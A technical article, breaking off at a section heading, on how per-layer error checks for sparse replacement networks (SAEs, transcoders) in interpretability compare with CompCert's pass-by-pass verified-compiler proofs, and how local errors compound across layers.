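# Layer-by-layer equivalence checks for replacement networks, and how local errors compound with depth

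## Replacing the layers of a network with sparse approximations

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. The network's layers are hard to interpret directly because a single unit, or neuron, often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to approximate a layer. This approximation is sparse, meaning that only a few of its units are active at a time, though it usually has far more units than the layer. Many of the active units correspond to something a person can recognise. Researchers then replace some or all of the original model's layers with such approximations and study the result, called the replacement model. Findings about the replacement model hold for the original only as far as the two compute the same thing, which researchers usually check one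 layer at a time.

### The residual stream and the layer map

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream as it passes through the network. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

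A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the stream of one word can pick up something from the words before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are the neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two parts as two additions. In slightly simpler notation, for layer l:

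m = x + attention_l(x)

g_l(x) = m + MLP_l(m)

Here x stands for the streams of all the tokens in a prompt together. Most models also rescale the vector before it enters each part, and we count that step as belonging to the part. The layer map g_l takes the stream before layer l to the stream after it. It includes the skip connection, which carries x through unchanged for the layer to add to.

The output of one layer map is the input of the next. If h_0 denotes the starting vectors and h_l = g_l(h_(l−1)) is the output of layer l, a network of L layers computes g_L(… g_2(g_1(h_0)) …). A final matrix then converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. Later layers access the text only through the stream, so a change at layer 3 can alter the input of every layer from 4 onwards.

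### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. In the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder gives each dictionary entry, or feature, a score, and the activation function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero score by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Gemma Scope 2 is an open collection of such networks for Google's Gemma 3 models. Its standard SAEs have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and training aims to keep roughly 10 or 100 of them active per token.

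Three activation functions are common:

- ReLU(z) = z if z > 0, otherwise 0.
- JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0, with a separate learned threshold θ > 0 for each feature.
- TopK(z) keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to 0.

For example, suppose the activation is (2.0, 0.3), the dictionary has four directions, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the encoder measures how far the activation points along each. The scores are 2.0, 0.3, −2.0 and −0.3. ReLU keeps the two positive scores, and the decoder returns the activation exactly. JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 and TopK with k = 1 both keep only the 2.0, so the decoder uses one direction instead of two and returns (2.0, 0), losing the 0.3.

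JumpReLU's threshold is useful because a feature's score is often slightly above zero even when the feature is absent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out that ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering all of the feature's scores can push the false positives below zero, but it also makes the correct activations too small. JumpReLU removes the false positives and leaves the other activations at full size. However, a small increase in a score that carries it past θ makes the feature's activation jump from 0 to θ. TopK can switch features just as abruptly when one score overtakes another. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, prefer TopK because it fixes the number of active features directly. Their training loss is then the squared reconstruction error alone, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU networks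 need an extra penalty for using many features.

An SAE reconstructs a vector that the network has already computed. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it takes an MLP's input and learns to produce that MLP's output, so it can replace the computation as well as its result. Skip transcoders add a linear term W_skip x to the output so that the sparse features don't have to represent the part of the MLP that is close to linear. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) notes that adding the identity matrix to W_skip turns a skip transcoder into a map on the residual stream.

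In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute the approximate MLP output at layer l as a sum over all the layers so far:

ŷ_l = W_dec(1→l) a_1 + W_dec(2→l) a_2 + … + W_dec(l→l) a_l

where a_j holds the feature activations at layer j. They train all layers jointly, on the squared error summed over layers plus a sparsity penalty. If every decoder that writes to a later layer is zero, what remains is an ordinary set of transcoders, one per layer. The extra decoders are expensive. For the 17 MLPs of the small language model in *Circuit Tracing*, a CLT has 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153 decoder matrices, where per-layer transcoders would have 17.

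### Assembling the replacement model

To replace layer l with a transcoder, one keeps the attention part and the skip connection and changes only the MLP:

ĝ_l(x) = m + TC_l(m)

If g_l and ĝ_l receive the same x, they compute the same m. The m term then cancels in the difference, leaving ĝ_l(x) − g_l(x) = TC_l(m) − MLP_l(m), so the error of the new layer map is exactly the transcoder's error. For an SAE on the stream after layer l, the new layer map is the old one followed by the SAE, and the difference is the SAE's reconstruction error. A CLT's output at layer l also depends on features from earlier layers, so its ĝ_l takes the earlier streams as additional inputs. A like-for-like comparison with g_l supplies all of these inputs from the original model.

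To swap one layer, we run the original model up to that layer, use ĝ_l there, and return to the original maps afterwards. Dunefsky and colleagues test transcoders this way. They replace one MLP with its transcoder and measure the change in the model's average next-token loss on a large body of text.

If transcoders replace layers 3 and 7, the one at layer 7 receives a residual stream that already contains the error from layer 3. A layer's clean input is the activation it receives in the original model, and its shifted input is the activation it receives after earlier layers have been replaced.

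When researchers replace all the MLPs at once, they must choose which of these inputs the encoders receive. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) names three protocols. In the error-propagating protocol, each encoder receives the stream produced by the replacement model. In the clean-input protocol, the original model runs alongside and supplies every encoder's input, so errors from one approximation don't affect the input to another. The single-layer protocol replaces one MLP at a time. All three would give similar results for a perfect imitation, but the results may differ for an imperfect one, and a headline such as "all MLPs replaced" can describe either of the first two.

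Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model propagates errors. Attention runs as usual on the modified stream, and the encoders, which were trained only on activations from the original model, receive activations from the replacement model. "Replacement model" on its own means this version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a variant for analyzing a single prompt, which freezes the original model's attention patterns and adds a correction for each layer's error.

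### Local error, accumulated error and output divergence

Write ĥ_l for the stream after layer l in the replacement model, so that ĥ_0 = h_0 and ĥ_l = ĝ_l(ĥ_(l−1)). Two quantities then need separate names:

Local error: δ_l(x) = ‖ĝ_l(x) − g_l(x)‖

Accumulated error: e_l = ‖ĥ_l − h_l‖

The bars denote the length of a vector. Local error compares two functions at the same input, while accumulated error compares two runs whose layer inputs generally differ after the first layer.

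Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1. Layer 1 adds 1, and its replacement adds 1.1. Layer 2 triples its input, and its replacement triples it and adds 0.1. Both local errors are 0.1 for any input. The stream goes from 1 to 2 to 6 in the original model and from 1 to 2.1 to 6.4 in the replacement model. The accumulated error is therefore 0.1 after the first layer and 0.4 after the second, of which 0.3 is the first layer's error, tripled, and 0.1 is new. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same breakdown for quantization, the practice of storing a network's weights with fewer digits. It divides the error after each block into a propagated part and a newly introduced part.

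Output divergence is how far the replacement model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. Unlike the previous two quantities, it shows directly whether the model's predictions have changed. The table lists the usual measures. In its last three rows, the original model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2, and the replacement model assigns them 0.6 and 0.4.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
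|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Squared distance between true and approximate vector, averaged over tokens | (3, 1) against (2.5, 1) gives 0.25 for that token |
| Unexplained variance | Mean squared error divided by the error of always answering with the average vector | 0.25 against 2.5 gives 0.1, or 10% |
| KL divergence | Sum over tokens of p · ln(p/q), with p from the original and q from the replacement model | 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09 |
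| Rise in cross-entropy | Increase in −ln(probability of the token that actually follows), averaged over text | The text continues with "Paris": −ln 0.6 + ln 0.8 ≈ 0.29 |
| Changed top tokens | Share of positions where the most likely token differs | "Paris" leads in both models: no change |

The last three measures can give conflicting results for the same change. If the text had continued with "Lyon", cross-entropy would have fallen by 0.69, although the two distributions would be just as far apart. KL divergence does not depend on which token follows, because it averages the rise in cross-entropy over all possible next tokens, weighted by the original model's probabilities. Here it is 0.8 × 0.29 − 0.2 × 0.69 ≈ 0.09.

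Researchers usually compute the first two measures on clean inputs, layer by layer. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), for example, gives figures for an image classifier that correspond to an unexplained variance of at most 0.04 at the first and last layers and about 0.14 around layers 7 to 9. McDougall and colleagues warn that unexplained variance doesn't measure how an error affects later layers. Two errors of equal length count the same, even if one has no effect on later layers and the other has a large effect.

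Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a case in which reconstruction error and KL divergence rank methods in opposite order. They kept only the most active neurons of each MLP in the language model Gemma 3 4B and compared the result with transcoders. On its own, this method left an unexplained variance above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. After they trained one linear correction per layer, KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, while unexplained variance stayed substantially higher. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, since the loss for the correction included KL divergence and transcoders normally learn from reconstruction error alone. Still, the result shows that a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee predictions closer to the original model's.

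Rises in cross-entropy are hard to judge without a reference point. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports a loss of 2.48 for a language model that predicts cell types, 4.63 when transcoders replace all its MLPs, and 12.67 when the MLPs are removed. The transcoders thus raise the loss by 2.15, which can also be reported as recovering 79% of the increase caused by removing the MLPs. The percentage sounds much better, but it depends on how much removal raises the loss. Gao and colleagues make the same point with a single SAE in GPT-4. It recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the activation to zero, yet the resulting model predicts text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

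### From layers to the network

Papers often report both local measures and output divergence. *DifFRACT* (2026), which trains transcoders for image generators, reports a normalised squared error of 0.04 to 0.23 for the transcoders on the image side of one model. In a separate test on 512 prompts, it compares a generator's outputs with and without 32 MLPs replaced at once. An output test like this covers only the prompts used, and it has to be repeated whenever one of the approximations changes. A rule for estimating output divergence from the local measures would therefore be useful.

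Researchers who read circuits off transcoders have no rule for deriving the error in a circuit from the errors of the individual transcoders. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the connection strengths between features describe the original model only to the extent that each transcoder matches its MLP, and that nobody has carried a bound on the mismatch through to the connections. Verified compilers, which translate a program in many separately checked passes, do have a rule for combining the results of those checks. For networks, the corresponding problem is to determine what small local errors δ_l, each measured on clean inputs, imply about the accumulated error e_L and the output divergence when every replaced layer passes its own check.

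## How a verified compiler is checked one pass at a time

A compiler translates a program from a programming language into instructions for a processor. It usually works in passes. Each pass rewrites the whole program to make it faster or bring it closer to machine code, and the next pass starts from the result. A mistake in any pass can make a correct program misbehave. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy began in the 2000s, comes with a proof that its translation preserves what the program does. Coq, software that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the proof. According to Chamois CompCert's *The CompCert verified compiler* (2026), CompCert now produces assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors.

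### What the compiler must preserve

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines correctness by a program's observable behaviour. A program can terminate, run forever or "go wrong", which means performing an undefined operation such as reading outside an array. Its behaviour also includes the sequence of its input and output operations. Write S ⇓ B if program S has behaviour B. A translation from S to T preserves semantics if

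S ⇓ B implies T ⇓ B, for every behaviour B other than going wrong.

The exception gives the compiler some freedom. If S divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and T then runs normally where S would have crashed. The definition requires an exact match only in behaviour visible from outside, so T may also use any registers, arrange its memory in any way and run at any speed.

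This version of the definition assumes that a program's inputs fully determine its behaviour. C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate the parts of an expression. For such a language, if S cannot go wrong, every behaviour of T must be one that S could have had.

A verified compiler has a proof that any program it outputs preserves the semantics of the source program. It may also stop with an error message. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejects every program would therefore count as verified, though it would be useless.

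### A simulation on a four-line program

Register allocation is a good example of a single pass. Before this pass, a program can use any number of variables. A processor has only a few registers, so the pass assigns each variable to a register, or to a place in memory when the registers run out. In the program below, the pass puts a in R1, b in R2, and c in R1 again. The last two columns show the state just after each line has run.

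| Line | Before the pass | After the pass | Values if the input is 5 | Variables still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = read() | R1 = read() | a = 5; R1 = 5 | a |
| 2 | b = a + 1 | R2 = R1 + 1 | a = 5, b = 6; R1 = 5, R2 = 6 | a, b |
| 3 | c = a × b | R1 = R1 × R2 | a = 5, b = 6, c = 30; R1 = 30, R2 = 6 | c |
| 4 | print(c) | print(R1) | both print 30 | none |

To prove that the two versions behave alike on every input, we first need to define when a state of one matches a state of the other. Leroy's rule requires both versions to be at the same point in the program, with identical memory, and every variable that the program still needs to equal its register. The rule can't require this of every variable, because after line 3, a is still 5 but R1 holds 30. That difference has no effect, since no later line reads a.

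Such a rule is a simulation relation if execution preserves it. The starting states must match, and matching final states must give the same result. In between, each step has to fit this diagram:

```
 s  ---- matches ----  t
 |                     |
step                  step
 |                     |
 v                     v
 s' ---- matches ----  t'
```

We are given that s matches t (the top) and that the source program steps from s to s' (the left side). We have to prove that the target program can step from t to some t' with the same input or output (the right side), and that s' matches t' (the bottom).

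For the four-line program, this takes one short argument per line. The states match at the start because the program needs no variables yet. Line 1 reads the same number in both versions, so a = R1. At line 2 we may assume a = R1, so a + 1 equals R1 + 1, and b = R2 afterwards. At line 3 we may assume a = R1 and b = R2, so the products agree and c = R1. Line 4 then prints the same number in both versions. None of these steps used the value 5, so the argument holds for every input.

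If the pass had also put b in R1, line 2 would overwrite a while the program still needed it, and the proof would fail there. The faulty program would compute 6 × 6 and print 36.

Here one source step always corresponds to one target step. Other passes delete instructions or split one into several, so *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) also allows a source step to correspond to several target steps or to none. If nothing else were required, a source program that loops forever without output could match a target program that has stopped. The proof rules this out by assigning each source state a measure that must decrease whenever the target takes no step and that cannot decrease forever.

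### Joining the passes

These are forward simulations, because they start from a step of the source program and find a corresponding step of the target. Two consecutive simulations can be combined into one. In the combined simulation, a state s of the first program matches a state u of the third if some state t of the middle program matches both. When s steps to s', the first simulation gives a step from t to a matching t', and the second gives a step from u to a u' that matches t', so s' matches u'. CompCert's *Module Smallstep* contains the full proof, including cases where a program takes several steps or none.

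For example, register allocation might put b in a stack slot instead of R2, and a later pass might place that slot at offset 8 in the function's memory. Register allocation guarantees that b equals the slot whenever the program still needs b. The later pass guarantees that the slot equals the word at offset 8. Together they guarantee that b equals the word at offset 8 whenever the program still needs b, and combining them adds no error.

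Kang, Kim and colleagues note in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation* that each proof can use whatever matching rule suits its pass. For example, the rule for constant propagation, which replaces variables with known constants, lets the target hold a definite value where the source value is undefined. Two passes can be joined as long as each has some simulation.

CompCert's *Module Compiler*, the file that puts the compiler and its proof together, lists 21 passes, one of which appears twice, and applies the joining lemma 20 times. Users can switch off some of the passes, and a skipped pass relates the program to itself. Because assembly code is deterministic, the file can then turn the combined forward simulation into a backward one, which starts from the steps of the assembly program. The final theorem is that if CompCert translates a C program successfully, the assembly code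 behaves only in ways that the C program allows.

The theorem covers compilation from a parsed C program to assembly code, but not the parsing or the assembler's translation into machine code. It depends on CompCert's formal definitions of C and assembly being right, which Leroy calls perhaps the most delicate issue.

### Proved passes and validated passes

CompCert's developers proved most of its passes correct once and for all. Such a proof covers every program that the pass could receive, so the compiler doesn't need to check that pass when it runs. Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* describes most passes as verified directly and some, such as register allocation, as validated.

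Register allocation is different because good allocators rely on heuristics that are hard to prove correct, while a finished allocation is much easier to check. CompCert leaves the allocation to unproved code, which CompCert's *Module Allocation* calls an external oracle. A validator then compares the program before and after the pass. The validator itself has a proof:

Validate(S, T) = true implies that T preserves the semantics of S.

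The validator described in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) first checks that the instructions correspond, for example, that an addition is matched with an addition and a multiplication with a multiplication. Then it goes through the program backwards and collects the equations that must hold for the results to agree. In the four-line program, line 4 requires c = R1. Line 3 makes this true if a = R1 and b = R2 hold before it. Line 2 makes b = R2 true if a = R1 holds before it. Line 1 makes a = R1 true, so no equations remain and the validator accepts.

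If b is in R1, the validator requires a = R1 to hold after line 2. But line 2 puts a new value in R1 and leaves a unchanged, so the validator cannot guarantee the equation and rejects the allocation.

The equations apply to any values the variables may have, so one successful validation covers every input to the program, unlike testing on a few inputs. The result holds only for that program, and the validator has to run again each time the compiler does.

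Proved and validated passes can be chained together because both guarantee that any program they return preserves the semantics of its source. The allocator and its validator act as a single pass that returns T if the validator accepts it and an error otherwise. The validator is proved to accept T only if T preserves the semantics of S, so the combined pass has the same guarantee as a proved one. Leroy states as a theorem that any compiler combined with a verified validator is a verified compiler.

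A validator sometimes rejects a correct translation, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. Gallium's *register allocation* notes that a failed check can be frustrating because it stops compilation, but it never yields wrong code. Proving one allocator correct directly, without a validator, took 4,800 lines. Rideau and Leroy point out that a validator also lets developers try new allocation methods without redoing any proofs.

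### Three premises

The argument from separate passes to the whole compiler rests on three premises:

1. Coverage: each check covers every state that the pass can meet.
2. Transitivity: if the first program matches the second and the second matches the third, then the first matches the third just as well.
3. Matching interfaces: what one pass guarantees about its output is what the next pass assumes about its input.

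By definition, a simulation requires the diagram to hold for every source step from every pair of matching states, including pairs that never occur in a real run. The proof therefore doesn't depend on which states earlier passes happen to produce.

Twenty passes lose no more accuracy than one, because correctness is transitive and no pass leaves a small discrepancy that could add up. A correct pass may narrow the set of possible behaviours but never adds one that its input program didn't allow. If the third program's behaviours all belong to the second, and the second's all belong to the first, then the third's all belong to the first.

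CompCert gives each intermediate language a single formal definition so that the interfaces between passes match. The pass that produces code in that language and the pass that reads it both use this definition in their proofs. Each proof also assumes that its input program cannot go wrong. The previous pass guarantees this, because a correct translation preserves that property.

Even compilers can fail to meet this last premise. Programmers usually split a program into several files, compile each separately and link the results. CompCert 2.4 supported this, but its proof covered only programs compiled as a whole. While extending the proof, Kang and colleagues found a bug that two files are enough to trigger. The first file defines a variable x and declares a constant pointer, xptr, whose value another file supplies. It sets x to 1, writes 0 to the location xptr points to, and prints x +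 x. The second file makes xptr point to x. The write therefore changes x to 0, so the program should print 0.

CompCert 2.4 produced a program that printed 2. When it compiled the first file, its analysis treated xptr as uninitialised because xptr was constant and had no value in that file. The compiler concluded that a write through xptr could not affect x and replaced x + x with 2. That reasoning is valid if the file is the whole program, as the proof assumed. The second file broke that assumption, but the theorem still held for the programs it covered.

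The fix was to ignore the "constant" label on variables that another file defines. Kang and colleagues then had to show, for 6 of the 19 passes, that the pass remains correct when it is given only part of the program. The other 13 were easy, because translating the files separately and then linking them gives the same result as linking them first and then translating. The extension took less than two person-months. CompCert's current proof includes a theorem for separately compiled files.

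Linking with handwritten assembly code is harder because no compiler pass produced it. Compiled C code may keep a value in a register that, by convention, called functions must restore before returning. If a handwritten function doesn't restore it, the C code can fail even though it was translated correctly. *CompCertM* (Song, Cho et al., 2020) explains that a proof about one module relies on conditions that the other modules must meet, and in return guarantees conditions they can rely on. Two such proofs combine directly only if these conditions match. A stricter matching rule for memory doesn't necessarily help, because it guarantees more about the module but also assumes more about the others.

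Replacing the layers of a network one at a time gives a similar chain, from the original model through partly replaced models to the full replacement model. Coverage would require the error bound on each new layer to hold for every input the layer can receive, including inputs shifted by earlier replacements. Transitivity would require two steps that are each within ε to stay within ε overall, but they guarantee only 2ε. Matching interfaces would require the check on each layer to assume no more about its input than the earlier replacements guarantee, whereas a check on clean inputs assumes that those replacements made no error.

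## What a check on a single layer establishes

A check on a single layer compares the new layer map ĝ_l with the original g_l and passes if they differ by no more than some tolerance ε. How much a pass establishes depends on which inputs the check uses, how it measures the difference between the two maps on each input, and how it combines those differences into one number.

### Inputs, measure and summary

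As a formula, a local check is

summary over all x in X of d(ĝ_l(x), g_l(x)) ≤ ε

The set X can be a sample of activations from the original model, a region such as all vectors within distance 1 of those activations, or every possible vector. The measure d can be the local error δ_l(x) or the output divergence from replacing only this layer. The summary can be an average or a worst case.

Suppose the stream is a single number x, the original layer leaves it unchanged, and the replacement multiplies it by 0.99. The local error is then 0.01 · |x|. The average error is 0.1 on a sample where |x| averages 10, and the worst-case error is 0.5 for x between −50 and 50. The error has no maximum over all numbers, because it grows in proportion to |x|. A worst-case check on a network layer therefore usually needs a bounded region of inputs.

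Researchers normally measure activation error on a sample and report the average. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse approximations for every MLP and attention part of a 15-layer chess network. On a random sample, the average length of each approximation's error was less than 0.3 times that of the true output, and each approximation explained more than 60% of the variance.

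These averages allow very large errors on a few inputs. For example, suppose 100 activations of length 1 average to zero, and an approximation makes an error of length 0.2 on 99 of them and an error of length 6 on the last. The error ratio is 0.26 and the explained variance is just above 60%, so the approximation meets both of the chess network's figures, although one of its errors is six times as long as the activation. The average does limit how common large errors are, since at most one input in ten can have an error ten times the average or larger. But this limit holds only for the sample and, approximately, for other text of the same kind.

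| Choice | Usual check on a layer | Compiler proof for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A sample of activations from the original model | Every pair of matching states |
| Measure | Length of the activation error | Equality of everything the program still needs |
| Summary | Average | Worst case, with no error allowed |

The length of an activation error counts error equally in every direction, whether or not later layers use that direction. The matching rule for register allocation, by contrast, ignored variables that no later line reads and required the others to match exactly.

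### Small errors in directions that later layers use

Suppose one SAE reconstructs the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as (0.9, 0) and (0, 1), and another reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, 0.9). Both use one feature per activation and have the same total squared error. If the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and ignores the second, the first SAE changes that layer's output by 1 on the first activation, and the second SAE doesn't change it on either. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that two reconstructions can have equal error and sparsity, yet each can preserve a quantity that the other distorts.

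Early evidence suggested that real SAE errors fall in unusually harmful directions. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities much more than replacing them with random points at the same distance from the original activation. Researchers therefore called the errors pathological.

The choice of random noise explains much of this gap. Gurnee's noise was equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary far more along some directions than along others. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore perturbed activations along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They scaled each perturbation to the length of the SAE error and measured KL divergence on about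 2 million tokens. The SAE errors generally had close to the same effect as these perturbations. The two effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers.

An earlier attempt at a better baseline moved each activation towards another activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this has an unusually strong effect because it also subtracts part of the original activation. An SAE error doesn't necessarily do that, so the comparison was unfair in the other direction and made SAE errors look too mild.

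The better baselines show that SAE errors are not unusually harmful, but length is still not a reliable measure of harm. In the experiment, two kinds of random perturbation of equal length changed GPT-2's predictions by different amounts. A bound on length has to allow for the more harmful kind.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) proposes a more detailed model of this sensitivity. It assumes that a network has privileged directions, each with its own weight, and that the response to an error depends on how far the error extends along each direction, raised to a common power p. If p is greater than 2, the response depends on whether the error is concentrated or spread out. For example, with p = 4 and two equally weighted, perpendicular directions, an error of length 1 along one direction contributes 1, while an error of the same length split evenly between them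 contributes 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

Unlike random noise, SAE errors are also partly predictable from the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used linear functions of the activations to predict the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Depending on the SAE, these functions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length. Larger SAEs also tended to make their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. An average over many tokens hides this pattern, and a text with many difficult tokens could have a much larger error than the sample.

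The part of the error that a linear function can predict may contain features the SAE has not learned yet. The remainder stayed roughly constant in some middle layers as the SAEs grew, so a larger dictionary may not remove it. Shi and colleagues likewise describe the residual as a mixture of structure that does not suit a sparse dictionary and errors in fitting the dictionary. They add that papers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, so the papers' figures are not always comparable.

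When Engels and colleagues inserted the two parts of the error into the model separately, each raised cross-entropy roughly in proportion to its length. Length can therefore be useful for comparing errors of a similar kind. But to turn a bound on length into a guarantee about the output, one also needs to know how strongly the later layers respond in their most sensitive direction.

### Large errors that do little harm

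Some errors don't affect a model's predictions, however large they are. The last step of a language model turns a score for each token into a probability, and adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A replacement layer would therefore fail a strict check on activation error if its error in the residual stream only raised all the scores equally, even though the model's predictions would be unchanged.

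Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons come close to this case, with a larger reconstruction error than transcoders but a lower KL divergence. The method counts each neuron in Gemma 3 4B as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations, and keeps only the strongest 32, 64 or 128 features per token. A linear correction then multiplies each MLP's pruned output by a trained 2,560 × 2,560 matrix, which starts as the identity. Without this correction the error is very large, probably because Gemma 3 normalises each MLP's output.

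Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried adding more terms to the correction, including a linear function of the MLP's input. The extra terms lowered the unexplained variance below that of the transcoders across the models they tested, but did not further improve KL divergence on Gemma 3 4B. Much of the variance they explained apparently did not matter for the predictions. This is better evidence than the comparison with transcoders, because the training objective stayed the same and only the form of the correction changed.

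But "did not matter" has two possible explanations. The errors may lie in directions that later layers ignore, or the corrections, trained partly to reduce KL divergence, may have learned to compensate for one another. A measurement on the whole replacement model can't distinguish them.

When only one layer is replaced, no other replacement can compensate for its errors. Lee and Heimersheim studied this case with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to minimise the change in the model's output instead of the reconstruction error. These SAEs generally have a large reconstruction error but a low KL divergence. They then lengthened the errors of SAEs at layer 6 while keeping their direction. KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82. Lengthening a harmless error can therefore make it harmful,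 even if its direction stays the same.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* retrained its transcoders on KL divergence before comparing them with a method that already optimised the model's output. Otherwise, any advantage that method had in KL divergence might have come from its training objective alone.

Measuring the output avoids rejecting a replacement for harmless errors, but the result depends on the layers that follow. Suppose a replacement at layer 3 makes an error of 5 in a coordinate that the original layer 4 ignores. The output does not change, so the check passes with a divergence of zero. If someone later replaces layer 4 with an approximation that gives this coordinate a weight of 0.1, the layer 3 error changes the new layer's output by 0.5. Layer 4's own check may have missed the unwanted weight because the coordinate was close to zero on clean inputs. A check on the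 output therefore applies only to one swap in an otherwise original model, while a check on activation error does not depend on the later layers.

### The same output from a different mechanism

A replacement can also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original's. This would be acceptable for a compiler, which only has to preserve visible behaviour, but interpretability researchers want to learn how the original model computes its output. The replacement's mechanism also determines what it does on inputs the check did not cover.

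Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates the problem with a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns almost exactly these two features per coordinate. Olah then added one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which occurred again and again in the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs p:

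p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here λ and b are learned numbers. The original layer does not treat p specially. The transcoder gains from memorising p because one active feature can then replace three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Olah found that whether such features appear depends on the product of p's frequency and the penalty's strength. They already appeared when p made up 5% of the data.

A simplified version with three coordinates shows the consequences. Suppose every training input is either (1, 1, 1) or has a single nonzero coordinate between 0 and 1. The following transcoder has four features:

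- ReLU(x_1 − x_2 − x_3), which writes to y_1
- ReLU(x_2 − x_1 − x_3), which writes to y_2
- ReLU(x_3 − x_1 − x_2), which writes to y_3
- ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − 2), which writes to all three

| Input | Original layer | Transcoder | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | yes |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | yes |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | no |
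| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | no |

The transcoder never uses more than one feature at a time and makes no error on any training input, so even a worst-case check over those inputs would pass with ε = 0. But if an earlier replacement shifts (1, 1, 1) by 0.1 in the first coordinate, the transcoder makes an error of about 0.14. On (0.5, 0.5, 0), it misses the output entirely.

The mistake is visible in the Jacobian, the matrix that gives how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. At (1, 1, 1), the original layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder's Jacobian is all ones. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, estimated with random vectors to save computation. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, although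 some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the results as preliminary and does not recommend matching the Jacobian exactly. If a model spreads a feature over neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains small entries that a good explanation should probably leave out.

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the corresponding measurement on a real model, Gemma 3 4B. At layer 22, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP was about 0.3, where 1 means they agree up to scale. Nearly all of this similarity came from transcoder features that closely match a single neuron, and the other features alone reached only about 0.05. No sparse approximation could reach 1, since a few dozen active features cannot reproduce every response of the MLP. But the pruned neurons are equally sparse, and in late layers they scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the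 transcoders. A transcoder can evidently approximate an MLP's outputs well while responding quite differently to small changes in its input.

Olah points out that checking every layer limits how far the mechanisms can diverge. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same list in very different ways, but if their memory contents also match after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Each per-layer transcoder has to reproduce its own MLP's output in a single nonlinear step, so it cannot easily rearrange a computation that spans several layers.

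### Two steps turned into one

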